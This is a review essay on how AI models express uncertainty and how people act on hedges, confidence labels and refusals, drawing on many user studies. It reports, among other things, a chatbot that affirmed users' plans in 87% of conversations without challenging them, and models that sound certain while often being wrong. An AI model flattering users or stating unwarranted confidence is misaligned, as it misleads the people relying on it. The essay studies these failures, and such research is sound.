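Even well-chosen words can mislead, because people read them differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises more than half a century of research showing that individuals give widely varying numbers for the same word, but that the averages are similar between groups. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that groups broadly agreed on all but one, "possible". A gardener may therefore misunderstand an assistant that says frost is possible.

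Even when readers interpret a word correctly on average, individual readers can make worse decisions because they misread it. Suppose "likely" stands for a 70% chance of frost, but half of readers take it to mean 50% and the other half 90%. The average reading is right, but every reader is wrong by 20 percentage points. Gardener B, whose covers cost $60, should buy them at 70% to protect her $100 worth of plants. If she reads "likely" as 50%, she leaves the plants uncovered and loses $10 more on average. A neighbour whose plants are also worth $100 but whose covers cost $80 should leave his uncovered. If he reads "likely" as 90%, he buys the covers and also loses $10 more on average.

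A single reader may not have an exact number in mind either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, native speakers read hedged answers and gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. The researchers therefore argue that a hedge should count as a range of probabilities, not one value.

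Readings also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers than most others to the least confident phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most confident ones. Each language had only seven to ten readers, and a model had written the phrases separately for each language, so the differences may lie partly in the phrases. The study may also understate how much people disagree. It excluded anyone who gave a confident phrase a minimum below 40% or a doubtful phrase a maximum above 60%, on the assumption that they weren't paying attention, but some of them may have read the words differently.

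### Words and numbers

A percentage avoids most of this ambiguity. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research from before today's chatbots in which people performed better, and came closer to trusting a system the right amount, when they were shown its confidence as a number. But it notes that people can find percentages hard to interpret and act on, and that ordinary language may be easier to understand.

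Percentages are also less useful when the model's estimates are poor. In the multiple-choice tests across seven languages, stated percentages were the worst-calibrated signal. Readers in Band and colleagues' study did well with percentages, but the model had been trained to produce good ones. Although words lose information when people read them, numbers from a model without that training may already be wrong.

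The better choice therefore depends on where the number comes from. If a weather service gives a 50% chance of frost, the assistant should pass on the figure, because turning it into "fairly likely" only adds a chance of misreading. If the assistant has only its own impression, it can give a rough number and label it a guess. When it uses a word, it can put the number beside it, as in "likely, about 70%", so that the gardener doesn't have to guess what the word means.

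Organisations that write for trained readers can instead agree on what each expression of likelihood means. Medicine and intelligence analysis have standard scales built on five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". People interpret these expressions in broadly similar ways, but most people who ask an assistant about frost have never seen such a scale.

### Reliance in different languages

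Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how models express confidence in five languages and how people respond to it. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each language, with an expression of confidence in every answer. The models partly matched how speakers of each language express confidence. In Japanese, where speakers often soften what they say, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong.

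Strong wording was a poor guide to accuracy. When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. For the smaller Llama model, the error rate for such answers ranged from 38% in English to 77% in German.

Bilingual participants then saw difficult geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Because the same people did this in English and in another language, a difference between the two is unlikely to come from the kind of people who speak each language. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on by the share of such replies that were wrong:

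| Language | Relied on strongly worded replies | GPT-4o's strongly worded replies that were wrong | Estimated risk of relying on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

Hedges are common in Japanese, and participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they took the hedges as a normal way of speaking and not as a warning. A developer who translates an assistant's English hedges word for word may therefore give Japanese users a weaker warning than English users get.

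This finding can be consistent with the lower numbers that Japanese speakers gave to confident phrases in the seven-language study. That study measured how confident the AI seemed, while this experiment measured whether people would rely on it. A reader can notice that an AI sounds unsure and still decide that its answer is good enough.

The risks in the table are rough estimates. They apply only to strongly worded replies, and they combine people's choices on geography questions with a model's errors on exam questions. People might also rely less on an AI when more is at stake than a trivia answer. GPT-4o and the Llama models are now old, so the pattern across languages is more likely to hold today than the exact figures.

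### Rewriting an answer with better hedges

Developers can also correct the wording after a model has answered, without retraining it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Estimate the model's confidence in its answer. The signal that worked best came from sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed.
2. Correct the estimate, using questions with known answers. If the model is right only 60% of the time when its estimate is 90%, the method lowers 90% to about 60%.
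3. Look up hedges that readers would take to mean roughly the corrected figure. The list records the average reading of each phrase and how much readings vary.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with one of these hedges.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five models and three sets of questions. They measured calibration error and a second score, which they call faithfulness divergence. It measures how much readers would have to change their beliefs on learning whether the answer was right. The score is worst when readers agree with each other and are confidently wrong. With agreement between answers as the signal, both scores improved on the models' original answers:

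| Question set | Fall in calibration error | Fall in faithfulness divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50% | 22% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 59% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45% | 66% |

The method also did better on both scores than telling the models to hedge when unsure. That instruction gives a model no corrected estimate to work from, so it may hedge correct answers and leave wrong ones unhedged. When Yeh and colleagues gave the rewriting model the corrected figures without the list of phrases, its hedges matched the figures less closely, so the list seems to help. The correction still reduced both errors when they fitted it on one set of questions and used it on another, though often by less.

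The main weakness is that no people took part in the main tests. Yeh and colleagues used three small language models in place of readers, both to build the list of phrases and to score the rewritten answers, so they chose hedges that suited the same models they later used for scoring. They did check the models against a set of human ratings, but human readers vary more than three models can show, and the list was in English. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it samples 20 answers to each question. A stronger test would give the original and rewritten answers to people, as Band and colleagues did, and measure the beliefs they form.

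## How people respond to hedges and refusals

When an assistant writes "I'm not sure, but I think it will freeze", a gardener may trust the forecast less, check another one, or act on it anyway. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used medical questions in an early study of such responses, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people less confident in a language model and less likely to accept its answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "there is uncertainty, but...", had less effect.

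Later papers describe the benefit differently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that the first-person hedges reduced reliance when the model was wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that the hedges reduced acceptance without making people more accurate. Both could be true if people also rejected more of the right answers.

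### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues examined this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which piece to place where. Only the AI sees the 24 pieces, many of which look alike. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may place the wrong one.

In the experiment, 210 adults in the UK took the person's role. They read the AI's message after a move, then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions of the game:

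| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones using the original message alone. The description helped because they could compare the piece with the one they had asked for, but it didn't make the AI sound less confident.

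For the third version, the researchers used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. People accepted 34% of those moves, down from 59% with the description alone. They accepted 74% of the right moves, down only slightly from 79%, and that drop could be chance. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

A real assistant can't look up the correct answers, so the fourth version used the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty. Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57% to 41% when the AI hedged them, but acceptance of right moves fell much further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves it didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people found the missing hedge reassuring.

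Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their evidence for harm is fairly weak, because they found no statistically significant difference in acceptance in any of their tests comparing this version with the description alone. They didn't test the fall from 87% to 49% separately. But people were clearly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with the AI's own hedges than with hedges from the answer key.

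The AI's hedges were only slightly better than random at flagging wrong moves. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. In a separate test, the researchers filled the board with similar pieces. The error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty barely changed, because it assigned nearly as much confidence to wrong look-alikes as it had to the right pieces.

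### Why a hedge has to separate right from wrong

Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of an answer by d percentage points, whether the answer is right or wrong. If hedges appear on a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones, they lower acceptance of wrong answers by d × w on average and of right answers by d × r. The gap between the two acceptance rates therefore grows by

d × (w − r)

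Suppose a hedge makes people 40 percentage points less likely to accept an answer. If the assistant hedges half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones grows by 20 points. If it hedges half of both, the gap doesn't grow. Stronger wording makes people reject hedged answers more often, but if the assistant hedges right and wrong answers at the same rate, people only reject more of both.

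Hedges that make people reject more answers, both right and wrong, can still be worthwhile if errors are harmful enough. In the puzzle study, compared with the description alone, the AI's own hedges would stop people from accepting about 4.4 wrong moves in every 100, but also 6.7 right ones. They would help overall only if accepting a wrong move does over 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The answer-key hedges would prevent 13.2 wrong acceptances and lose only 1.8 right ones, so they would help even if errors were fairly harmless.

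For a well-placed hedge to help, the reader must also be able to do better than follow the AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores led people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. People's decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Likewise, "I'm not sure" helps the gardener more if she can look up another forecast.

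### Uncertainty about a word, a step or a whole answer

A single hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They recruited 192 people in the United States, most with a university degree and none with a medical job. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions using responses from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the response or search the web.

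One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information, and three other groups of 48 each saw a different display:

- one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a score for each step of the reasoning, in a diagram of arguments for and against the conclusion
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less sure of the word

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% with no uncertainty information). The step-by-step scores didn't change how often people agreed, but they made people check less. People who saw the scores opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had based their decision on the AI's answer (74% compared with 68%).

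The single score had no significant effect on agreement or checking. Both the single score and the step-by-step scores made people slightly less confident in their own decisions (4.09 and 3.96 respectively on a five-point scale, compared with 4.25).

No display made people significantly more accurate. All four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly. With yes-or-no questions and an AI that is wrong half the time, accuracy depends only on how well people separate its right answers from its wrong ones:

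accuracy = 50% + (agreement with right answers − agreement with wrong answers) / 2

The shaded words raised people's agreement with right answers from 83% to 89% and with wrong answers from 52% to 57%. The increase in agreement with wrong answers nearly offset the increase with right ones, so people agreed more often without getting more questions right.

People who saw the step-by-step scores checked less, but it is unclear whether this did any harm. They were about as accurate as those who saw no uncertainty information, and checking may not have helped much with questions this hard. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and being very confident in them, but got only half right.

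The three displays differed in appearance and in how Villavicencio and colleagues obtained the scores, as well as in level of detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. The researchers also left the scores uncalibrated to reflect what current systems might show. Better-calibrated scores might have led people to check different questions, or to gain more from checking.

### Directing people's checks

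*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people checked the right things, which counting checks doesn't show. The participants were 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. Each reviewed two long AI answers before passing them on to an imaginary teammate, and could check only five statements in each answer.

Participants saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence of one answer. For the other, they used U-Lens, which marks doubtful words, sentences and links between facts, and ranks them by how much they need checking. It also explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

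| | Labels on sentences | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checked statements judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. U-Lens therefore saved effort, but the study was too small to show whether it improved people's judgement of what they checked.

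Several participants worried about errors the tool had missed. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The tool's marks thus have the same weakness as hedges, since readers may pay less attention to an unmarked error than they would if nothing were marked.

### Confidence labels and sources

Many assistants could show a confidence label or a list of sources beside each answer. *When Should I Trust This?* tested such indicators on 5,151 adults in the United States who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong plant advice, for example, was to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight.

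Some screenshots had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources with a sentence about confidence, while others had no indicator. The researchers set confidence high or low independently of whether the answer was right, so the experiment could only show how much the indicators swayed people, since they couldn't help anyone spot an error.

Confidence indicators had little effect on how accurate people thought answers were. On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was about as small, with ratings of 3.78 and 3.63. A misleading confidence indicator could therefore cancel out most of the difference people saw between a right answer and a wrong one.

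The kind of indicator also had little effect on trust. Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, by less than a sixth of a standard deviation. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect, while the answer's correctness made a difference of almost two standard deviations.

The ratings don't measure what people would do, because participants had no decision to make and no sources to open. In interviews with eight AI users, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident AI had already verified its answer, so there would be no need to check it. Even a well-calibrated "85%" could discourage someone who reads the label this way from making a useful check.

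In a survey of 1,000 other users, nearly all said they checked answers at least sometimes. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the AI's sources, or read what others had written on the topic. One of the least common checks was asking the AI how confident it was.

### Advice after an abstention

When an assistant declines some questions, people may also treat its other advice differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis fixed in advance. They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, participants picked an option, read the AI's message, and could then change their choice.

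The AI gave one group advice every time. The other group twice saw only "No advice available" between the third and sixth decisions. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they hadn't chosen.

| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted by self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Advice accepted by everyone else | 73% | 68% |

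The self-rated experts were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. The fall among everyone else was not significant, but the effect of abstaining differed significantly between the two groups. How people responded to abstentions depended on how skilled they believed they were, and was not predicted by how well they actually chose before seeing advice.

The abstentions seem to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions where these participants had first picked a poor option. With constant advice, acceptance fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later, although the drop was only marginally significant. With abstentions, acceptance went from 61% to 67%.

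Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to weigh each recommendation against their own view. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 rather than 2.6 on a five-point scale), while the others reported no change. But in the researchers' own analysis, lower effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose.

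The AI abstained at random, even though participants had read that it would give advice when its input was likely to help. Its advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm, but the same increase in acceptance would lead people to make more mistakes if an assistant often gave bad advice. An exploratory analysis suggests that abstentions improved the self-rated experts' final choices relative to everyone else's.

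### Satisfaction with refusals

People tend to dislike refusals, even when the alternative is an answer they doubt. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 adults in the United States an AI's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw nine true and nine false answers. In the other four groups, the AI refused to answer either two or four of the questions, either without giving a reason or with a brief explanation that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

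Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale, and were less satisfied with them. They were least satisfied with refusals, which scored nearly two points lower for satisfaction than the average for true and false answers.

Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also reacted better to refusals that directed them elsewhere. None of the refusals in this experiment did that.

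People disliked individual refusals, but their overall ratings of the AI didn't differ significantly between the five groups. The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who preferred the AI that never refused by 0.41 points. They were also worse than others at telling its true answers from its false ones.

When an AI sometimes refused to answer, participants didn't think its other answers were more accurate. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people don't see refusals as a sign of care. But participants were right in this experiment, because half of the answers the AI did give were false in every group. People might respond differently to an assistant that mainly refuses questions it would get wrong, if they could notice that pattern.

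### Why reliance and satisfaction don't measure usefulness

More reliance on an AI can be good or bad. At the AI's 36% accuracy in the puzzle study, people would accept about 50% of all moves with the answer-key hedges and 54% with the AI's own hedges. An evaluator who measured only reliance would see almost no difference, even though 53% of the moves accepted with the answer-key hedges would be right, compared with 40% of those accepted with the AI's own. Even a right answer doesn't help someone who would have made the same decision without it.

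Trust is an even less direct measure of what people decide. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and notes that records of conversations show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Trust and reliance can also change independently. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health questions, the 384 people who saw information about the risks of AI trusted it less than the 116 who didn't (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale), but the two groups were about equally confident in their decisions on whether to rely on it.

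People usually rate their satisfaction with a reply before they see the outcome, so their ratings can favour the worse reply. Suppose the gardener asks how far to dilute a concentrated spray. If the assistant makes up a figure, she may be fairly satisfied, use the spray, and lose $100 worth of plants. If it refuses, she may be annoyed, read the label on the bottle, and save them. If the label had been missing and the made-up figure happened to be safe, the refusal would have been less useful, but she would probably have given each reply the same rating as before.

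## Experiments that measure people's decisions

To find out whether a made-up figure or a refusal helps the gardener more, an experimenter has to give some people the figure and others the refusal, see what they do next, and compare their results with those of people who read neither. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand what counts as a good result.

### What an experiment has to specify

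*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out what researchers need to know before they can conclude that people decided badly. They need to know the states, actions and payoffs of the decision problem, and how the information relates to the state, such as how often frost follows each forecast. They can then calculate the rational benchmark for the information participants saw.

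Researchers also have to tell participants beforehand how they will score each choice. For example, participants might see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Without that explanation, some will treat getting wet as a disaster and others as a nuisance, and the researchers can't tell whether someone misread the forecast or just feels differently about rain.

Participants also need some way to judge how far to trust the AI. For example, if they must decide whether to book a flight after seeing its details and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, researchers could first show them a sample of past flights, with the AI's predictions and whether each was delayed. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI help. Of the 39 that reported flaws in people's decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information to find the best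 choice in at least one version of the task.

An experiment that doesn't meet the whole standard can still show that an answer helped. If researchers randomly choose who sees the answer and score everyone the same way, the difference in average score between the two groups shows the answer's effect, even if nobody knows the best possible score. But researchers need the best possible score to explain a small effect, because without it they can't tell whether the answer contained little useful information or people used it badly.

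Telling participants everything also makes an experiment less realistic, because most people who ask an assistant for advice don't know how often it is right. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation, without telling participants how the AI produced it. People hardly changed their beliefs when a recommendation confirmed a strong belief. They changed them much more when it contradicted one, and less when they had started out unsure. The changes alone can't show whether people changed their beliefs too much, since that depends on how accurate they had reason to think the AI was.

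### Medical scenarios with and without a chatbot

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem, such as a sudden and very severe headache during a night out. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

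Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms in each scenario. Participants completed up to two scenarios each. Three groups each talked to a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

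When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did equally well at choosing the right action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

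Bean and colleagues cite a study that found a similar result among radiologists, who read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for every condition that a model mentioned:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
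|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first problem was that participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants began by describing only some of the important symptoms, and they mentioned more later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

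Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were on it, so they chose only slightly better than by picking from the suggestions at random. The choice might have been easier if the model's answers had indicated which condition was most likely, or most dangerous to miss, but the experiment didn't test this.

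The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

### Why simulated users missed the problem

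Neither exam questions nor conversations with other models playing patients, two tests a developer might run before releasing a medical assistant, would have predicted these results. The models usually passed when tested on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the success rate among people using it was below 20%.

Bean and colleagues simulated patients by giving a model one of the scenarios and telling it to get help from one of the three assistants. The simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time, about as often as the assistants did when they read the whole scenario. They named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one, whereas people's choices varied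 much more. People were no more likely to name a relevant condition in the scenarios where simulated patients did.

One likely reason is that a model playing a patient repeats more of what it has read than a person does. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, people left out the fact needed to fix a plan about six times as often as simulated users did. A simulated patient is probably also better at picking the right condition from a list, since it has much of the same medical knowledge as the assistant.

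### How far the result applies today

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. This most limits the result on choosing an action. The models alone were right in 56% of cases and participants in about 43%, so always following the models would have raised participants' accuracy by only about 13 percentage points. A current model that chooses the right action more often could help them more. It might also ask about symptoms people leave out, which would reduce the loss from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would do any better.

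Users' low success rate in naming conditions is harder to attribute to the models' age, because the models could already identify nearly all the relevant conditions. To raise that rate, a newer model would have to help users include more of those conditions in their final answers.

Members of the control group could search the internet, so the experiment measured what a chatbot adds to internet search, not how useful it is to someone with no other source. The scoring also treated all wrong actions alike, so going to hospital when the doctors would have called an ambulance counted the same as staying at home. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was, and a score that weighted dangerous delays more heavily might have shown differences between groups that looked equal.

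### Advice in place of "I don't know"

Sometimes the best decision is to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. Participants were given six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI for advice on each question.

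In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with fixed AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows results from the experiment in which participants saw a reminder of this rule before every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

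| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the payment rule, people without AI lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 36 cents, so the AI's decision value in this task was about minus 33 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

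Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more questions right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. The pattern was nearly the same when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results.

The wrong advice also made people more confident. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people with no money at stake rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the ratings, is that people mistakenly believed the AI. With money at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at 74, and answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. If they meant their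 rating as a probability, answering was the sensible choice given what they believed.

The participants' belief may also have been reasonable, since they never saw the model's name and had little basis for judging how well it knew films. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Three stronger models all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

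The choice of questions supports a clear conclusion about how people respond to bad advice, but the losses don't measure the average effect of using an assistant. If the AI had usually been right, the same drop in "I don't know" answers could have made people better off. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the drop would be as large in that case. The experiments also counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so they can't show whether people expressed any doubt when they repeated the AI's suggestion.

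### Acting differently with the same beliefs

An answer can affect a decision without changing what someone expects to happen. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) studied how about 4,000 Americans respond to inflation. Economists have long found that when people's expectations change, their spending changes less than standard models predict. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that many people don't know what to do about higher prices. Someone who expects inflation could buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move savings out of a bank account, but may do none of these.

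An experiment in July 2026 randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group learned the actual past inflation rate, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. This design separates the effect of changing people's inflation expectations from the effect of advising them how to act on those expectations.

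People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. People's uncertainty, explanations for inflation and understanding of economic concepts were largely unchanged.

An evaluator who measured only readers' forecasts, as Band and colleagues did, would have missed most of this effect. These results suggest that many people who know the right probability still need help choosing the right action, even though they could in theory work it out themselves. A gardener who hears "50% likely" may also need to hear that covers are worth buying at those odds.

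The trial shows that advice changed spending. To show that it also improved spending, researchers would need to say what each household should have done. Spending less may be wise for a family with no savings, for example, but unnecessary for one that was about to replace a failing boiler before prices rose.

### Preferring the adviser without following it

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants strongly approved of an AI's advice but did not detectably change their behaviour. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, so the choice involved real money.

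| | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Discussed it with the AI | £25.80 |
| Discussed it with a person | £28.30 |
| No discussion | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. People still rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by at least about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words.

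One reason for the lack of effect is that the AI affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversations where it suggested an amount to people, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Testing the model alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of the advice people got, as it did in the medical experiment.

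The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a £10 fall in the average donation after talking to the AI to a rise of about £1. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human, though the donation result was the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did.

The unchanged donations may not count against the AI. No amount is correct for everyone, and someone who had already thought about the gift may have had no reason to change it. The preference ratings can't show whether the unchanged donations count against the AI, for the same reason that satisfaction ratings can't.

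### Choosing an outcome to measure

Depending on the experiment, researchers measured whether people chose correctly, what they gained or lost, or what they did later. Researchers can also measure regret, here meaning how much worse a choice was, on average, than the best one available given the evidence.

The measures can rate the same decision differently. The table applies three of them to a night that had a 50% chance of frost but stayed mild. One gardener paid $20 to cover $100 worth of seedlings, and another left identical seedlings uncovered.

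| Measure | Covered the plants | Left them uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in hindsight | No | Yes |
| Payoff | −$20 | $0 |
| Regret | $0 | $30 |

Researchers can identify the better decision on a single night only by using regret. If they follow enough nights, payoffs will also show that covering the plants is better, because leaving them out loses $50 on average.

Counting correct choices works best when someone can establish the right choice independently, as the doctors did for the medical scenarios. It works badly when the evidence can't settle the question, because scoring choices by what happened later rewards lucky guesses, and scoring them by an expert's verdict may penalise people who reasonably weigh the risks differently.

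Payoffs work well for questions whose answers will eventually be known, such as whether frost comes, as long as there are many cases and the participants face known costs. Regret needs fewer cases because it removes the effect of luck, but someone has to supply the probability of each outcome. That is easy in a laboratory, where researchers can decide how often each outcome occurs, but much harder for a new treatment tested in only two small trials.

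Researchers can still identify some mistakes without agreed probabilities. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better whatever the market did. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points. A chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points, even when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale. Both chatbots would have been rated as effective if the experiment had measured only how often people followed the advice.

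The same approach can work when experts disagree. Suppose a gardener can buy covers for $20 to protect $100 worth of plants. If the experts' estimates of the chance of frost run from 30% to 60%, the gardener should buy the covers whichever expert is right, so a grader can count not buying them as a mistake. If the estimates run from 10% to 60%, neither choice is clearly wrong, and a grader shouldn't mark down either.

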